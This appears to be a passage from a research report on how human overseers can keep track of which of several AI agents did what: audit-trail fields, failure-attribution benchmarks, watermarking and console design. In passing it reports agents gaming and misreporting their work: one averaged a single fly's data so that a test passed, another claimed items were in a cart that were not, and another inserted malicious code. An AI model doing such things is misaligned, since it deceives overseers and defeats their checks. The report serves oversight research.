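This study tested causal blame rather than source memory. The advisers had different jobs, and nobody asked the players to remember which one had said what. An overseer who remembers every source correctly could therefore make the same mistake, because the agent that made a change may not have caused the failure. Parakh and Feigh recommend feedback that shows how much each decision contributed to the result.

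### Scoring agents from records

A score based on records removes the memory errors, because the log records the agent's name. The score does not need to cover every task. If the overseer of the ten agents properly checks 20 random tasks from each agent's 100, they will find on average four errors by the bad agent and 0.4 by each of the others. Even with only a fifth of the work checked, that tenfold difference is much clearer than the 5.6 errors against 3.6 in a remembered record with 80% misattribution.

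The sample should be random and the same size for every agent, or the overseer will again check the most suspected agent the most. The overseer should also decide whether a result is wrong before seeing which agent produced it. A colleague or a script can hide the agents' names, as in the self-test.

A basic scorecard could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent version | Migration agent, with its model and instructions as of 1 March |
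| Kind of task | Changes to database settings |
| Tasks checked | 20, chosen at random |
| Errors found | 2, one of them serious |
| Cause, if known | One ambiguous instruction, one misread file |

The number of tasks checked matters as much as the number of errors, since two errors in 20 tasks are far worse than two in 200. Scoring each kind of task separately prevents an agent from looking unreliable only because it has the hardest work. The agent's version also matters because a new model or new instructions may change its behavior, so its old score may no longer apply.

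Finding the cause from a log can be difficult. An overseer who doesn't know the cause should leave that row blank instead of entering the agent they usually suspect.

Small samples still leave a lot of uncertainty. If an agent makes two errors in 100 tasks, the 95% interval for its true error rate is about 0.6% to 7%. For an agent that makes five errors, the interval is about 2% to 11%, so the overseer has no good reason to treat the two agents differently. For one that makes 20 errors, it is about 13% to 29%, which is enough to justify closer checks.

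Impressions are still useful for deciding where to look. If the checkout agent seems to have become careless, the overseer can check 20 of its recent tasks and 20 similar ones by another agent before changing either agent's permissions. These extra checks should not count toward the regular score, because the overseer chose them out of suspicion.

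## Keeping an audit trail that settles who did what

Agents act through software that can record everything they do, so one can object that an overseer's memory hardly matters. A colleague who wants to know which agent changed the connection limit can search the log for the name of the setting. Similarly, Willison's agent recovered his lost feature from session logs.

A complete audit trail, meaning a stored record of who did what, when, and on whose instruction, is more reliable than anyone's memory for settling which agent took an action. But it only helps if it identifies the right agent and if someone opens it and can understand it.

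Memory also affects whether anyone opens the log. An overseer who feels sure that the migration agent made the change has little reason to check it, and people can feel almost as sure when they misremember a source as when they remember it correctly.

### Whether people open the log and understand it

Developers seem to read logs selectively. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight as spot-checking and quick judgement rather than full review.

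People can read the record and still miss what matters in it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, whose agent browses the web and displays a record of each step. Each person ran three tasks at once. Together, the person and the agent got one of nine completed pizza orders wrong, along with five of ten recipe lists and ten of 12 comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium comparisons, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six people noticed.

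The failed pizza order shows a different problem. According to the record, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two.

In a later study, 12 other people judged whether an agent's finished answers were right, using either the ordinary record or a redesigned one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. They judged 73% of answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77% with the new one. Judging from the published averages, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each version. Their average confidence in those mistaken judgements was 3.6 on a seven-point scale with the ordinary record and 4.8 with the new one. The study was small, but it suggests that a clearer record can make people more confident without helping them find more errors.

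These participants had a harder job than the colleague who asks about the connection limit, because judging an answer can mean following a whole run, while finding out who made a change may take only one entry. *HANSEL* (2026), a study of how people verify web agents' work, warns that full logs can overwhelm ordinary users. Passi and Singh add that the relevant records are often scattered across plans, tool calls, memory and other parts of the system. So it helps to put everything needed to identify the source in a single entry.

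### What each entry should record

| Field | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | An identifier that no other running copy has ever used | A restarted agent looks like the one it replaced |
| Model and version | The exact model that produced the action | Nobody can tell whether an update caused the error |
| Role | The assigned task, such as data migration | Nobody notices that an agent acted outside its task |
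| Instructions in force | The version of the standing instructions, and any later rules or edits | The overseer assumes that the agent had a rule it never received |
| Parent agent | The agent or person that started this instance or gave it the job | A subagent's action has no traceable origin |
| Tool call | The exact command, its result, and the values before and after | The record contains only the agent's description of what it did |
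| Time | When the action started and ended, from one shared clock | Events appear in the wrong order |
| Approver | The person or standing permission that allowed the action, and what the person saw | An automatic approval looks like a human decision |
| Origin of relayed claims | Who passed each claim on, who first produced it, and from what evidence | A repeated result looks like an independent check |

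The software that runs the agents, often called the harness, should write these entries, because an agent that signs its own entries can put the wrong name on them. The harness should also store the entries where the agents cannot edit them.

The logged tool call should include the command itself because an agent's summary may not show how it reached a result. Passi and Singh describe an agent that had to average the movement of a group of fruit flies but used data from only one. That fly happened to move at nearly the group's average speed, so the answer passed the test, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had done the work. Recording the value in the database after the action, rather than the value in the agent's message, would catch errors like the one in the pizza order.

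The approver field needs to show how the person authorised the action, as well as their name. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes which agent caused an outcome from who authorised the agent to act. A person can authorise an action by approving it individually, by approving a plan that includes it, or by granting a general permission days earlier. These differ in how much the person knew about the action.

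When one agent reports something about another, the audit trail should name both the agent that made the report and the agent it concerns. According to *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026), memory systems for group conversations can confuse the two, so the system it describes stores them in separate fields. If the stock agent reports that the migration agent's test failed, the stock agent is the speaker and the migration agent is the subject. The audit trail should also identify the agent that ran the test, which may be neither of them.

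### The entry for the connection limit

For the change in the online shop, the entry might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent instance | migration-0047, started 2 March at 09:31 |
| Model and version | The supplier's model, release of 10 February |
| Role | Move old data into the new database |
| Instructions in force | Version of 1 March; plan edited by the overseer on 3 March at 13:48, changing the new limit from 300 to 200 |
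| Parent agent | None; the overseer started this instance |
| Tool call | Set the connection limit to 200; before, 100; after, 200 |
| Time | 3 March, 14:12:07 to 14:12:09 |
| Approver | Standing permission for database settings, granted by the overseer on 2 March; no individual approval |
| Relayed claim | "Expect about 280 connections at peak", from checkout-0039; original source, traffic report for the November holiday sale; not rechecked |

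The overseer can now answer the colleague's question in under a minute. The migration agent changed the limit, and nobody approved that action. But the overseer had edited the number in the plan and granted the permission that let the agent act. An overseer who reasoned "I approve most of its requests" would have falsely remembered approving the change.

The last row also shows where to look for the cause. The estimate covered a holiday sale, but the checkout agent didn't mention that when it passed the number on, so the investigator can open that agent's log at the time of the message.

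Writing nine fields by hand for every action is impractical, but the harness can record most of them automatically because it already has the information when it runs a command. When an agent relays a claim, however, the harness may be unable to determine which message the agent relied on. Agents can be required to attach the original result's identifier whenever they pass on a result, and the harness can check that the original exists.

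### Instance, role or model

The migration agent and the checkout agent are copies of one model. One can argue that naming the copy that acted is therefore pointless, since any other copy in the same position would have done the same, and replacing migration-0047 with a fresh copy would fix nothing.

This is a good argument about faults in the model, but copies stop being interchangeable once they start work. Only the migration agent had received the holiday estimate and held the permission to change database settings. It may also have made other changes based on the same estimate, which someone would have to find and undo. Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so two copies with identical instructions may act differently.

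The right unit depends on what the overseer needs to do next:

| Unit | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Correcting current work, undoing changes, reconstructing an event | Find everything migration-0047 did after it received the estimate |
| Role | Changing permissions, instructions or the division of work | Require individual approval for every migration agent that changes a database setting |
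| Model | Dealing with an error that recurs across roles and instructions | Report to the supplier that the model misreads a certain file format |

If another instance makes the same mistake when given the same instructions and files, the fault isn't limited to the first instance. Changing only the instructions, then only the model, can show which one contributes to the mistake.

One rerun is not enough. If a fresh copy makes the mistake with probability p, the chance that n reruns all avoid it is

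(1 − p)ⁿ

If the problem occurs in 20% of runs, a single rerun will go well 80% of the time, and an overseer might wrongly blame the original instance. It takes 14 reruns to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%.

When a log records which instance took each action, an investigator can later group the actions by instance, role or model. The investigator cannot identify the instance from a log that records only the model.

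### How a log loses track of the agent

**Shared credentials** can hide which agent made a change. Suppose all six agents log in to the database through one account called "shop-admin". The database's log will show only that shop-admin changed the limit, so any of the six could have done it, or the overseer if they also use that account. The investigator can compare the time of the change with each agent's session, but this may fail if two agents were active at once or the machines' clocks are out of sync. It is safer to give each instance its own credential and cancel it when the instance stops.

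The record can also name the wrong actor. A subagent may finish a job and shut down with only its parent's name recorded. A restarted instance may keep its predecessor's name. A command that an overseer types into an agent's terminal may later look like the agent's. The harness can prevent these errors by issuing a new identifier at every start and blocking any tool call that lacks one. Commands that people type need their own label.

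Even a log with every name in it can be too long to use. One collection of failed agent runs in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) averages 156 steps per run. At that length, 35 sessions a week, the figure for the companies with the most parallel use, would produce about 5,500 steps. Most steps only read files or try things out in the agent's own folder. A separate index of actions that change shared systems, spend money or contact customers would let an overseer find them without deleting the rest of the log.

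A team can test its audit trail before a dispute arises. Someone picks 20 recent changes from the database's own history and tries to trace each one to a single agent instance and an approver or permission. If they can trace only 15, about a quarter of such changes might be untraceable, although with a sample this small the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly a tenth to nearly half. The sample comes from the database because the agents' log would not show changes it had missed.

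The company should also check who holds the records. If an outside supplier runs the agents, the company may not have the full log. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations that deploy agents secure audit rights, including access to incident records and an independent review.

### Standards and law

Two technical standards cover much of this specification. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is a general vocabulary for describing where data came from. It links things to the activities that produced them and to the people or software responsible. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It divides a job into timed steps called spans, each of which can point to the step that started it. It also has conventions for AI models and agents.

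| Field | In PROV | In OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A software agent | Agent name and identifier |
| Parent | "Acted on behalf of" | Parent span |
| Tool call | An activity | A tool-execution span |
| Instructions | A plan that the agent followed | System instructions, which teams can choose to record |
| Relayed claim | "Was derived from", "had primary source" | A link between spans, or a custom field |

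PROV suits relayed claims particularly well because it distinguishes a primary source from a later version. OpenTelemetry is more practical for recording live systems. Its agent identifier can refer to a configured agent that several running copies share, so a team that wants to tell the copies apart should add an instance identifier. The team should probably also add its own field for the approver.

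Work on agents' identities is at an earlier stage. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The institute asked for comments on topics including how to log agents' actions reliably and connect them to a person's authorisation. The paper sets no requirements, so companies still have to choose their own scheme.

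The European Union's AI Act makes some logging compulsory. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 14, on human oversight, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, and intervene or stop them.

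These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

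One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published the quality management standard for high-risk systems and were still developing the rest.

Coding agents that maintain an online shop would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act's logging duties would not cover the connection limit. An agent that screens job applicants usually would count, but Article 12 only lists purposes for the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation. It does not require a field identifying the agent instance. A company could therefore keep the logs the law requires and still be unable to tell which of six copies of an agent rejected an applicant.

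### Finding the cause in a complete log

A good log shows who changed the limit, but working out which agent caused the outage takes judgement. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could make that judgement. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents.

They looked for the decisive error in each failed run. Let Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. Take a run τ in which agent i made a mistake at step t, and let τ′ be the same run with that mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to fit. The mistake is decisive if

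Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If a run contains several decisive errors, the responsible agent is the one that made the earliest. In the shop, the checkout agent is responsible by this definition if it would have prevented the outage by saying that its estimate covered a holiday sale, even though the migration agent changed the limit.

A weakness of the definition is that fixing the first mistake and making every later step correct will rescue any achievable task, even if another agent had already fixed that mistake. In practice, people had to judge which mistake led to the failure.

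Three experts spent 84 hours between them labelling the logs, about 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They settled doubtful cases by discussion. Their consensus became the answer key, so the study doesn't independently measure how accurate people are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the step people choose as decisive often comes after the step where a wrong belief first entered a plan or list of facts.

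Models have improved at matching the experts' answers. The 2025 results below are for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Luo and colleagues tested newer models on Who&When and on LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 much longer logs.

| Test | Model and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | GPT-4o, best method for each measure | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, reading the whole log | 65.8% | 28.3% |
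| Who&When, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 with CoLFA | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA, 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with CoLFA | 51.6% | 21.8% |
| LongRCA, 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash with CoLFA | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The rows are not fully comparable. The 2025 figures average over tests with and without the correct answer to the agents' task, while Luo and colleagues supplied that answer for Who&When but not for LongRCA. They also did not run Claude Sonnet 5.5 on LongRCA, so the longer logs are not the only reason scores are lower there. Length does seem to matter, since accuracy at finding the step fell almost to zero in logs of 93 to 130 steps in the 2025 study.

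Luo and colleagues' method, CoLFA, starts from the final result and works backwards. It looks for handoffs between agents, and for distinctive numbers, names or phrases that recur in different steps. It then gives the model detailed records of the connected steps and a brief overview of everything else. On LongRCA, CoLFA used less than half as many tokens as giving the model the whole log, and found the right step far more often.

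The method has to infer which steps are connected. An audit trail with fields for the parent agent and the origin of each claim would record many of those connections directly. This might improve accuracy, but the experiments did not test it.

An overseer can use such a tool to decide where to start reading. In about a third of the LongRCA logs, CoLFA's answer was within five steps of the decisive error, so reading the 11 steps around it would find the error. This is useful in a log of 156 steps, but not accurate enough to assign blame.

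Methods for identifying the agent at fault may be more reliable across many failures than in a single case. In one system that Zhang and colleagues examined, all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual runs.

Sometimes no agent caused the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that the harness produced the final answer in almost half the runs in one part of a benchmark. A tool that can attribute failures only to agents might attribute an error from the model's supplier to the web-browsing agent. The harness and outside services therefore need their own identifiers in the log.

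*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a harder case, in which many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm and no single step is decisive. No one agent is responsible in that case, so better records cannot identify one.

In the same study of long-running agents, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure in 72% of failed runs. No agent acted on it in 88% of those cases, or about 63% of all failed runs. An investigator who thinks the traffic estimate was wrong should therefore search the earlier log for figures that disagree with it.

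*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log can become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation", and recommends keeping a person responsible for any causal conclusion that has serious consequences.

### When only the text is left

People copy agents' words into emails and reports without copying the log. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could still tell which agent wrote which part.

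Ordinary models did only slightly better than chance at identifying which agent wrote what. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned 28% to 32% of tokens to the right agent when four agents had contributed, and 19% to 22% when six had. Random guessing would give 25% and 17%. An overseer who struggles to tell six agents apart by their writing has much the same difficulty as these models.

Nian and colleagues' own method plants a signal as the text is written. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes how likely it is to choose each word. An auditor who holds all the keys calculates how well each token fits each agent's key. Writing x_j(a) for the fit between token j and agent a, the auditor averages over a window of w tokens starting at position t:

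f(t, a) = [x_t(a) + … + x_{t+w−1}(a)] / w

The agent with the highest average score over a stretch of text probably wrote it, and a lasting change in the scores suggests another agent took over. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. The signal did not significantly change accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

They also removed the agents' names from the Who&When logs. The method that reads the whole log at once then found the responsible agent in 4% of cases, down from 54%, and the other two methods never found it. Restoring the names from the hidden signals raised the figures to between 22% and 24%. This is still less than half of what the best method achieved with the names in place, so the signals can serve as a backup for a log but not replace it.

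Every agent must be set up for this approach in advance, and a company that rents its models may be unable to change how they choose words. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and Nian and colleagues did not test it against attempts to forge or remove it. Because the score is an average over a stretch of text, a single sentence about a connection limit may be too short to trace to an agent.

### When an AI system does the remembering

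Instead of reading the log, an overseer might ask an AI assistant who said what. Many assistants use a memory system that extracts facts from past conversations and stores them. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such systems handle group conversations, using 745 questions about simulated workplace discussions.

The best memory system answered 46.0% of questions correctly. A plain keyword search scored 43.2%, higher than the other four memory systems. It passed the original messages it found to the same answering model. On questions about decisions that had changed, no system scored above 28%, and one scored below 5%.

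Yang and colleagues trace much of the problem to how the systems store messages. The systems were designed for conversations with one user, so they turn messages into separate facts and lose track of the discussion's structure and who was speaking. Some also overwrite an old statement when a new one contradicts it, even if the two came from different people. If the stock agent says a table has 15 columns and the checkout agent says 14, such a system may keep only the later number, leaving the overseer unaware that the agents disagreed.

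These scores don't measure how often an assistant names the wrong speaker. Many questions depended on who was asking or what a term meant to that person. The researchers also kept only questions that a simpler system had failed, which lowers all the scores. The memory systems used GPT-4o mini, an old model, to process the conversations, and newer models may lose less information.

Still, the success of keyword search suggests a low-effort precaution. The team should keep the original messages with their authors' identifiers, and any AI-written answer or summary should link to them.

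## Designing displays that keep sources apart

A display can make agents distinctive, so the overseer later remembers which one made a claim. It can also show the source next to each claim, so the overseer doesn't need to remember it. Most of the evidence on making agents distinctive comes from memory experiments. Studies of people using agent consoles and records are more relevant to showing the source.

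The shop's overseer needs help identifying agents both at the screen and away from it. While the agents' windows are open, a label can show which agent sent each message. But when a colleague asks across a desk about the connection limit, the overseer can't see a label and has to remember which agent was involved or go and look.

### Cues that could mark an agent

People often use writing style to tell sources apart, but six copies of one model share a style. When *The AI Memory Gap* asked participants how they had told their own work from the AI's, 58% mentioned writing style, such as tone, grammar or length. To replace this cue, a display could give each copy a fixed position, colour, voice, face or name.

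Such a cue might help people recognise a message, or the voice or face itself, without helping them remember which agent sent which message. They need to remember that to answer the colleague's question.

Some evidence suggests that **position** helps people remember sources. *Control the source* tested memory for supermarket items in 18 people, eight of whom had damage to part of the left frontal lobe. Participants' scores, which covered both the items and their sources, were higher when location was a valid cue. Location stops being a valid cue if a console moves the most recently active agent to the top, so each agent's window should stay in one place.

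The direction of a sound may also help. In *Spatial Audio Rendering for Real-Time Speech Translation in Virtual Meetings*, 47 people listened to simulated meetings with English translations of four languages. According to the trade publication Slator, playing the translation from the speaker's side of the screen more than doubled listeners' chances of answering a comprehension question correctly. The largest gains were in knowing who had said what. In *Listening to two-talker conversations in quiet settings*, separating two talkers in space did not significantly improve listeners' memory of what was said. These results are compatible, because direction could help people identify a speaker without making the words more memorable.

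Interruptions may disrupt memory for voice less than memory for position. In *Distinct talkers combat catastrophic failures of spatial attention due to interruption*, listeners recalled syllables, and an interrupting sound reduced their accuracy much more when the talkers had the same voice. The researchers suggest that working memory links a sound only weakly to its location. Their test covered a few seconds, so it doesn't show that an overseer would remember an agent's voice a week later.

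Other experiments on voices mostly concern recognition. In *A sound effect*, Stevenage, Neil and colleagues (2018) found that people recognise distinctive voices better than typical ones, but recognising a voice is different from remembering what it said. Campeanu and colleagues found that hearing the original voice again helped people recognise both words and speakers, so replaying an agent's message might help the overseer. Earlier studies they describe had mixed results on whether a merely similar voice helps.

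**Colour** is easy to add, but no experiment seems to have tested whether colouring each agent's messages helps people remember which agent sent them. Results for other cues may not apply to colour. *Does Expecting Matter?* tested two forms of source memory: memory for the colour of words and memory for the cues that had preceded them. People's expectations and the words' emotional content affected the two differently.

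Seeing a photograph of each speaker did not make the Harvard students accurate. The photographs may have helped a little, but the experiment had no condition without them for comparison.

The evidence that **names** help is stronger for sending instructions than for remembering reports. Students were better at remembering whom they had told something when they said the recipient's name, and wrong-patient orders were less common when newborns had more distinctive names.

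Naming an agent for its role might also help people remember what it did. In *Context and semantic object properties interact to support recognition memory*, people more accurately remembered which scene had accompanied an object when the two fitted together. The name "migration agent" similarly fits a database change. But people can also guess a source that fits, and in the experiments on household items, people remembered unexpected sources better after correcting for guessing. A role name may therefore help least when an agent acts outside its role.

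### When there are too many agents for a cue

None of these results shows whether a cue that helps with two agents still helps with twenty. Overhearers choosing between two speakers in the experiment by Brown-Schmidt and colleagues were far more accurate than the Harvard students were with six, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to show the effect of the number of speakers.

Some cues can distinguish only a limited number of agents for practical reasons. Twenty separate windows, for example, would not fit on a screen. Long and colleagues found that ten of 14 experienced developers arranged their sessions so they could check any of them at a glance. Five of the ten split the main screen between two to four sessions, which made the windows so small that the developers easily missed details.

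An overseer who starts 35 sessions in a week cannot give each one an easily distinguished colour. If the console gives a stopped agent's colour to a new one, the overseer may correctly remember a blue message but blame the agent that is blue now. Colour should therefore mark the agent's role, and a number that is never reused should identify the instance. Overseers are unlikely to remember a label like "migration-0047", but they can search for it.

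### Showing the source beside each claim

A visible label shows the source even if nobody remembers it. *The AI Memory Gap* describes two tools that mark who contributed what. HaLLMark, by Hoque and colleagues, keeps a history of a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions to a text. IdeationWeb, by Shen and colleagues, arranges ideas in a diagram like a mind map and colours human and AI ideas differently.

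HaLLMark's designers aimed to support accountability, ownership and compliance with outside policies and did not discuss memory. *The AI Memory Gap* suggests giving a person's own work and AI-assisted work different colours, animations or ways of interacting, so that people also remember the difference later, but does not test the idea.

Both tools separate people from AI, whereas the shop's overseer also has to separate six agents from each other. When one agent passes on another's result, the label needs to name both:

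- Claim: the tests pass
- Run by: test-suite-0052, at 13:58
- Passed on by: checkout-0039, at 14:20
- Code changed since the run: yes

This label prevents the overseer from assuming that the checkout agent ran the tests, and the last line shows that the result may be out of date. As with the audit trail, the harness, not the agent, should fill in the label.

A source label helps only if the overseer reads it. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had inserted malicious code. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the code, and they said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. A small grey label naming the source will probably get less attention than a warning.

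### Three studies of an agent's action record

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how to present an agent's work. In the first of their three studies, people using the ordinary record of a web-browsing agent missed small but important errors, such as an estimated ticket price. The researchers then designed three summaries of the record:

- **Flowchart:** the agent's main steps, joined by arrows.
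- **Citation:** a short explanation of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what the task required and a list of the agent's assumptions, both linked to screenshots.

In the second study, 12 people judged three finished answers with each design, and two of the three were wrong. The full record was always available.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
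|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

Each design had its own tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart can show a sensible sequence of steps without revealing that one of them failed.

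Others accepted a wrong answer because the display showed evidence for it. A source label could also make a claim seem better supported before anyone has checked it.

For the third study, the researchers linked the specification directly to the full record and highlighted the evidence in it. Twelve new people each judged four answers with the ordinary record and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong. The last column gives Hedges' g, the difference measured in standard deviations.

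| Measure | Ordinary record | New display | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Average time, when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, out of 7 | 5.1 | 4.7 | −0.23 |

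People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, although the 95% interval for this effect just includes zero. In the table, only the interval for confidence in wrong answers (0.01 to 1.88) excludes zero. With so few participants, the sizes of all these effects are uncertain.

The last two rows are the most worrying. With the ordinary record, people were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases, so their confidence no longer gave them a reason to recheck the wrong answers.

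The checklist's green ticks may be one cause. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly reported it as met. In the shop, a tick beside "load test passed" should come from the test program's recorded result.

A display can correctly label the source of a false claim. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence varied little across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied substantially. A team choosing between two displays should therefore measure the errors people make with each, rather than their confidence.

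*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that an AI model's success at identifying the agent responsible for a failure depends partly on how the record is arranged, but it did not test people.

### What people stop remembering

Cognitive offloading means storing information outside one's head, as when someone writes a shopping list instead of memorising it. If a display always names the agent, the overseer has less reason to learn which agent is doing what and may be worse at answering questions when the display is closed.

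Long and colleagues offer some evidence of this from a console they built, also called ParallelPilot. Its dashboard gives each agent its own row, shows the agent's status, and highlights questions the agent needs answered. The console also helps plan the work and saves summaries of each session. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, had up to 20 minutes to complete six small coding tasks with the console and another six without it.

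| Measure | Without the console | With the console |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help, rated out of 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress, rated out of 7 | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knew what each agent was working on, rated out of 7 | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Felt in control, rated out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |

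Of the three kinds of awareness, knowing what each agent was working on is the closest to source monitoring, and it improved the least. Its gain fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The small rise in feeling in control could easily be due to chance.

The interviews suggest why. Two developers said that in their usual way of working, each time they switched sessions they had to reconstruct what the agent in that session was doing, which reinforced their memory. Another described using the console as "giving up my internal representation". A fourth said they would focus less on each agent and more on overall progress.

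Only a few people made these remarks, and Long and colleagues did not test anyone's memory afterwards. The remarks show that offloading is plausible, but not how much an overseer would forget.

Even a large loss of memory could be worth accepting if the overseer uses the display. Suppose an overseer without a display names the right agent 50% of the time, and that relying on a display reduces their memory to 30%. If they look up the source on a share a of occasions, and the display is always right, their overall accuracy is

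a + (1 − a) × 0.30

This is above 0.50 when a is more than about 0.29, so an overseer who looks up the source at least three times in ten would still do better than before. Someone who relies on the display during the work but answers from memory a week later would do worse.

A live dashboard could easily put the shop's overseer in that position. If it shows only what each agent is doing now, last Tuesday's status will be gone by the time the colleague asks. Each card should link to the agent's history and remain searchable after the agent stops.

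### How many agents one person can supervise

Research on robots and drones gives a rough way to estimate how many machines one operator can handle, a number called fan-out. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), earlier researchers proposed that it is approximately

fan-out = time a machine can work alone ÷ time the operator must spend on it

An agent that works for 12 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention gives a fan-out of six. If the overseer spends another minute working out which agent is asking and what it was told, the fan-out drops to four. Clear source labels might therefore let one person supervise more agents, even if they don't improve memory.

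Published figures for how many robots one person can supervise depend heavily on the task. In those early simulations, the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites work in which one operator commanded eight to 12 robots. *GURU* (2026) describes field studies for DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the operator's workload repeatedly passed the overload threshold. American civil rules allow a person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver.

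A swarm operator can send one order to a whole group and may never need to know which robot carried out which part, but the shop's overseer needs to know which agent changed the database. The figure of 100 therefore does not mean that one person could keep track of 100 software agents.

Drone operators struggle to combine scattered information. *FleetScape* notes that many interfaces split it between camera feeds, panels of readings and maps, which makes it hard to maintain a coherent picture of the fleet. Someone overseeing AI agents in six terminal windows has a similar problem. Fan-out measures only how many machines a person can keep working, so an overseer who keeps eight agents busy all day could score well and still be unable to say afterwards which one did what.

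### Distinct names and the cost of an "AI employee"

Even if distinct names help, giving agents human names can cause problems. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, by Krass, a writer for an MIT research initiative, includes a manager's account of an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong at the manager's organisation, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), researchers at Boston University and the consulting firm BCG, tested the effect of presenting AI as an employee. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. About a week later, they gave managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. Each manager was randomly assigned to be told that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, an AI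 employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. The analysis covered 813 people.

The table compares the AI employee with the AI tool. The review score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many errors people caught with how many of their corrections were justified.

| Outcome | Effect among all managers | Effect where AI agents were already on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Review score | −0.004 | −0.069, from 0.44 |
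| Asked for another review when this could cost them money | +2.6 points | +22 points, from 50% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | −1.7 points | −9 points, from 51% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | +3.2 points | +8 points, from 19% |

Across all managers, no effect was statistically significant. The fall of 0.069 is about 16% of the subgroup's score with the AI tool. Managers in that subgroup were no worse at reviewing the human employee's work.

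Public accounts often omit this limit. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) says that managers identified 18% fewer errors, without mentioning the subgroup. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also presents the effect as general. The paper supports the narrower claim that the label may weaken review in organisations that already treat agents as staff.

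Even that claim needs some caution, because a small subgroup can give a misleading estimate of an effect's size. If 23% of the 813 managers were in this subgroup, it had about 190 people, or just over 60 for each description. Still, Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided managers by AI use, industry or company size, which makes their explanation more credible.

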